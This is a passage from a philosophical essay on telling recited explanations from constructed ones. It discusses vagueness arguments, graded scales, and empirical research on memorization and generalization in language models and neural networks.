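Fit and common causal structure concern the process that produces an answer. Compression, range and command of the reasons concern an ability, which a person still has while reciting or asleep. Origin concerns who deserves credit for the explanation. New wording is a property of the text and is only weak evidence about the process, the ability or the credit.

The conflict is clearest in the teacher's case. She has the ability and deserves the credit, but on an ordinary day she doesn't go through the process. diSessa's student J, by contrast, constructed her two-force account of the tossed ball, but it was wrong, so it gave her no command of the real reasons. An examiner should prefer the teacher to J, because examiners want to know what people can do. A journal editor investigating plagiarism would ask about origin and could ignore both ability and process.

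The words "recitation" and "construction" describe how an explanation came about, so which one applies depends on the process that produced it. That favors drawing the line by fit. Common causal structure is then evidence that the right kind of process was available, and range is the best evidence available without examining the system's internals. Neither can replace fit, because a system may have the right structure and not use it.

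In the table, "yes" means that the case counts as construction by that criterion.

| Criterion | What it concerns | Verbatim reciter | Block's machine | Phrase program | Template student | Experienced teacher | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | text | no | no | yes | yes | no | usually |
| Compression | ability | no | no | no | yes, for temperatures | yes | probably |
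| Common causal structure | process | no | no | only among words | yes | not while reciting | untested |
| Fit to the explanandum | process | no | no | no | in part | only checks the fit | untested |
| Range | ability | no | no, though its answers pass | no | in part | yes | probably |
| Command of the reasons | ability | no | no, if it has no beliefs | no | in part | yes | disputed |
| Origin | credit | no | no | no | shared | yes | shared |

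## Should the two-way division be kept, graded or dropped?

"Recitation" describes repeating a textbook paragraph, and "construction" describes working out the sauna explanation for oneself. Neither word fits the template student, who worked out one link and had memorized the rest. The options are to keep both words and accept some unclear cases, put explanations on a scale, replace the division with several separate questions, or stop using the words. The old puzzle about heaps (the sorites paradox) seems to be a reason to stop using them.

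### From whole answers to single words

Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap. If that is always true, someone can remove the grains one at a time and still have a heap when a single grain is left. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, after the Greek word for heap. A similar argument applies to stored explanations:

1. Someone who reproduces a stored 100-word explanation in one piece is reciting.
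2. If joining stored pieces of some length is reciting, then joining pieces one word shorter is reciting too.
3. Therefore, someone who joins single stored words is reciting.

Everyone who speaks joins stored words, so on this argument nobody has ever constructed an explanation.

Explanations made of equally long pieces can differ in whether they were constructed, which counts against basing the division on length. Two people may join the same three fragments about benches, one because she has compared the bench with her skin and the other because she remembers the order of the sentences. The phrase program joins the smallest pieces of all without constructing an explanation. The heap puzzle alone doesn't show that length is the wrong basis, because whether something is a heap depends on how many grains it has, even though no number marks the change.

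The length of the stored pieces matters indirectly, because it limits how many joins there are. A 100-word explanation has no joins if it is stored whole, four if it is stored in 20-word pieces, and 99 if it is stored as single words. So the second premise can fail at the first step. Suppose someone has stored the first 99 words of an explanation and has to supply the last one, which is either "colder" or "hotter". The whole explanation depends on that word, and she may have worked out which it should be.

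One can build another sorites on what governs the joining. Imagine that an experimenter reverses the result of someone's comparison between bench and skin and leaves everything else alone. The effect on the last word is

influence = P("hotter" if the comparison gives "warmer") − P("hotter" if it gives "colder")

This value is 1 for someone who relies entirely on the comparison and 0 for someone who ignores it. Intermediate values are realistic, since Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" partly through Texas and partly by a direct association, but none of them marks the point where construction begins. The lack of a cutoff makes "construction" vague only in the way "heap" is vague. That is a reason to drop the division only if a useful distinction needs an exact border.

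### Day and night

People who want to keep the two-way division can argue that a borderline case doesn't erase the difference between clear ones. Edmund Burke remarked in 1770 that nobody can draw a line between day and night, yet light and darkness are still tolerably easy to tell apart. Similarly, the verbatim reciter and diSessa's student W still differ even if the template student is hard to classify.

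Measurements sometimes show a gap between the two ends. When Pham measured how far each generated image was from the nearest training image, the distances formed two clusters, one of near-copies and one of clearly different images, so Pham could put the border between them.

An exact border in an arbitrary place causes more trouble than a vague one. A common test for memorization gives a model the first 32 tokens of a text and checks whether it continues the text without a single wrong token. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, repeated this test on sequences from a published list of memorized texts, and 10 to 20 percent failed. Tiny numerical differences between computers probably caused the failures. They changed only a small fraction of the tokens, so the models had evidently stored nearly all of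 these texts.

The comparison with day and night has a weakness. People who disagree about whether it is still day agree on what to measure, which is the height of the sun. Astronomers can therefore define civil twilight as ending when the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon without controversy. But people judging the template student disagree about what to measure. Some care whether the temperatures determined her words, and others whether she could explain the bench covered in foil. Clear cases at both ends can't settle that disagreement because they differ in all these ways at once.

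### A scale from reciting to reasoning

Even word-for-word memorization comes in degrees. The law article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes it loosely as placing unusually high probability on particular sequences from the training data. If a model gives each of a passage's 32 tokens a probability of 0.99 and samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it reproduces the passage 72 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent at 0.95 per token.

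Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found something like a scale inside a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. They looked for components of the weights that matter little on average across a large sample of text but may matter a lot for a few passages. They removed these components from three layers and tested the model again.

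| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reproducing memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit could also damage one step of an answer and leave the rest intact. In a problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model correctly worked out that they had 20, 80 and 160 animals, in the same words as before the edit. It then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

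These results fit a scale, but it seems to measure how widely the model shares the components behind an answer, and probably not how far the answer is constructed rather than recited. Mathematics came out closer to memorized text than factual recall did, although people normally think of arithmetic as something they work out. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized the sums or needed specialized components to calculate precisely. Common facts also survived better than rare ones, although stating either from memory is equally recitation. The model remained about as good at naming a country's largest city, while its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent.

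*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts another finding that suggests a single scale: one pattern of internal activity can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for recall. But the pattern classifies the questions, and a model can still use memory to answer one that calls for reasoning.

The philosopher Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a scale from memorization to full understanding. On this scale, a system is further from memorization the more it compresses the regularities of its subject and the more kinds of irrelevant change it can handle. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood still more because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

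Freeborn expects compression and robustness to rise together, but they need not rise equally. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for compression and 0.3 for robustness, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.6. On a plain average, A is ahead, 0.60 to 0.55. If robustness counts double, B is ahead, 0.57 to 0.50. Anyone who wants a single scale therefore has to justify their choice of weights.

### A category in the middle

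The division could instead have three categories. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorization, comprehension and reasoning. *Memorization* here means reproducing a sequence of tokens almost exactly, which tends to fail when the wording changes. *Comprehension* relies on learned associations that survive rewording. In one of the paper's examples, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a model can choose "populated areas" from a list just because it associates that phrase with "people". *Reasoning* is a search through intermediate steps that uses the results so far to determine what to do next and when to stop.

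With this middle category, an answer that stays correct when the question is reworded doesn't automatically count as reasoning. The category also helps explain how practice changes what a test measures. After seeing three math problems of some type, a model may have to search for the solution to the next one, but after seeing 10,000 it may only have to complete a familiar pattern.

A model can join fragments either by association or by search, though, so comprehension isn't the same as recombination. Comprehension also covers very different things. Nwadike and colleagues count grokking as comprehension, which puts a network's exact method for adding numbers in the same category as the association between "people" and "populated areas". The template student would probably belong there too, because she always makes one comparison and then stops, which is hardly a search, even though the comparison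 determines her answer. Adding this third category doesn't resolve the dispute about whether making that comparison is enough.

### Several kinds of memorization

Memorization itself may be more than one thing. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied the texts that a family of models called Pythia could continue word for word, and sorted them into three groups:

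- *recitation*, for texts with more than five copies in the training data, such as software licenses and Bible verses;
- *reconstruction*, for texts that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern, such as a numbered list of chapters;
- *recollection*, for all the other texts the models had memorized.

Their "recitation" is narrower than the ordinary word, which also covers reproducing a rare text from storage. Their "reconstruction" may involve no stored copy, since a model that has learned to count can continue a numbered list it has never seen.

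To find out whether the groups were more than labels, Prashanth and colleagues tried to predict which texts a Pythia model would memorize. They fitted a separate statistical model to each group. Together, these predicted memorization better than a single one fitted to all texts or three fitted to groups found by a computer search. The exception was recollection, where Pythia had not memorized many of the texts they picked out. The causes of memorization also differed between groups. Another copy made a rare text more likely to be memorized but hardly mattered for a text that already had more than five. Recollection made up 4.5 percent of what the smallest model had memorized and 11.3 percent of what the largest had.

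Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, doubt that the groups correspond to different processes. They trained image-recognition networks to tell the groups apart using maps of which tokens a Pythia model links to which. The worst-recognized group scored 64.7 out of 100, compared with 89.0 for a simpler division into guessed, recalled and non-memorized texts. Three groups are easier to tell apart than four, but a gap remains after correcting for chance, at about 53 against 84. Recollection did not stand out as a separate process, and Dentan and colleagues suspect that many supposedly rare texts have near-copies in the training data. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which models assembled a memory from such near-copies, which makes even a word-for-word reproduction a recombination in those cases.

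Eichin and colleagues did find a difference during training. Learning from other text tended to overwrite the often-repeated passages in a Pythia model, so the model needed the repetition to keep them. The same learning hardly disturbed the rare passages the model had memorized. This is compatible with what Dentan and colleagues found, because a model can learn two texts in different ways and still reproduce them in the same way. Only how the model reproduces a text bears on whether it is reciting.

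### Why good learners memorize rare cases

Evidence of memorization doesn't count against generalization, or the reverse, though people often treat the two as rivals. Suppose, for example, that someone learns how materials feel from 1,000 random examples. Common materials account for 80 percent of questions. Another 10 percent concern 100 rare materials, such as soapstone, each coming up about once in 1,000 questions. The last 10 percent concern 100,000 oddities, each coming up about once in a million. The learner can't infer how a rare material or an oddity feels from the others, so she will get it right only if she has memorized an example of it.

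About 37 of the rare materials and about 100 oddities will appear exactly once among her examples. Memorizing the 37 materials prevents mistakes on 3.7 percent of future questions, while memorizing the 100 oddities prevents them on only 0.01 percent. But she can't tell a rare material like soapstone from an oddity after a single example, so she has to memorize all 137 to get the benefit of the 37.

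Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved a general version of this. If rare kinds make up a large enough share of the data, as they often do in images and text, a learner has to memorize some single examples to generalize nearly as well as possible, including some that turn out to be useless. His measure of memorization is

P(correct on an example after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it)

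If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the difference is 0.85, and the learner has memorized the answer. One of Feldman's calculations uses 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds of thing, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. The best possible error rate is about 15 percent, and a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

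Memorizing one example can also help with new ones. A stored photograph of a rare bird may help a network recognize other photographs of that species. The theorem concerns the labels of examples, not whole texts, and it doesn't imply that all memorization is useful. *SoK* (2023) points out that a mislabeled example looks the same in training as a useful rare one. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorizing can make a model worse if many labels are wrong. The survey also says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

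Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) extended Feldman's idea to recombination in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*. They trained small networks to add the values of three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters, each with a value from 0 to 9 and shown exactly once in training. In the test, two of these characters appeared together for the first time.

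Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results did well, with error scores between 0.14 and 0.18. When a penalty on large weights kept them from memorizing, their scores rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that mixed the three images starting in its first layer memorized the training data almost as well but had an error score of 23. The successful networks therefore needed both the memorized values and a way to combine them. Similarly, someone's explanation of a soapstone bench isn't a recitation just because they memorized how soapstone handles heat.

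### Three separate questions

The networks of Zhou and colleagues show that one system can store pieces as well as another but be much worse at using them. This supports splitting the two-way division into separate questions about how large the pieces are, what governs their assembly, and how far the result generalizes. The answers vary too independently to be placed on a single scale.

| Case | Size of the pieces | What governs the joining | How far the result carries |
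|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reciter | a paragraph | nothing to join | one kind of case |
| Phrase program | single words | which words usually follow | not reliably to any case |
| Person who adds "coldness" and "heat" | single facts | a fixed rule that ignores the direction of flow | not to hot settings |
| Template student | a few sentences with gaps | a comparison of temperatures | to any temperature, but not to foil |
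| Child explaining the sauna for the first time | single facts | a comparison of temperatures | perhaps no further than the sauna |

The child and the template student both base their explanations on the temperatures, although the child uses smaller pieces and the student's method applies to more cases. The phrase program uses the smallest pieces of the three and does the worst.

Splitting the question into three is compatible with keeping the two-way division, provided that the division no longer has to cover size and range as well. Construction is a matter of process, so only the question of what governs the joining is about construction. The other two should have their own words, such as "coarse" or "fine" for the pieces and "narrow" or "wide" for the range. This meets the objection that splitting changes the subject, because someone who asks whether a model constructed its explanation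 can still get an answer instead of three further questions.

This also suggests a better way to grade explanations, which is to check each join separately and report which ones the explainer worked out. The template student, for example, worked out the direction of heat flow but had memorized that the direction mattered. A score of one out of two would be less informative, because joins differ in importance.

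### Words of praise and blame

One argument for dropping the words is that people often use them to express approval or disapproval. Saying that someone knows a text by heart is praise for an actor but criticism of a physics student. Similarly, calling a model's answer a recitation often expresses a low opinion of the model more than a finding about the answer. A second argument is that someone who knows which questions a system can answer, and how often it fails, seems to know everything of practical importance about it.

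Freeborn offers some support for this. He calls the arguments over memorization versus generalization, and over interpolation versus extrapolation, "proxy battles" that people fight because they have no agreed definition of understanding. But he thinks both arguments capture something important, and his remedy is to define understanding more carefully. The parity argument gives another reason for suspicion, because people often criticize models for reusing material in ways they accept from one another.

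Dropping the words "recite" and "construct" makes sense for whole systems, since the same model can recite one answer and construct another. But a list of abilities can't replace those words for particular answers, because a model can have an ability without using it, just as the experienced teacher can construct the explanation she is reciting.

The difference can affect how a model responds to corrections. Suppose a model explains a diagnosis by citing a patient's swollen ankles, and a nurse then reports that the swelling came from another patient's record. If the model actually based the diagnosis partly on the swelling, it should reconsider the diagnosis. If it was reciting a standard list of reasons, it may remove the swelling from the list and leave the diagnosis unchanged.
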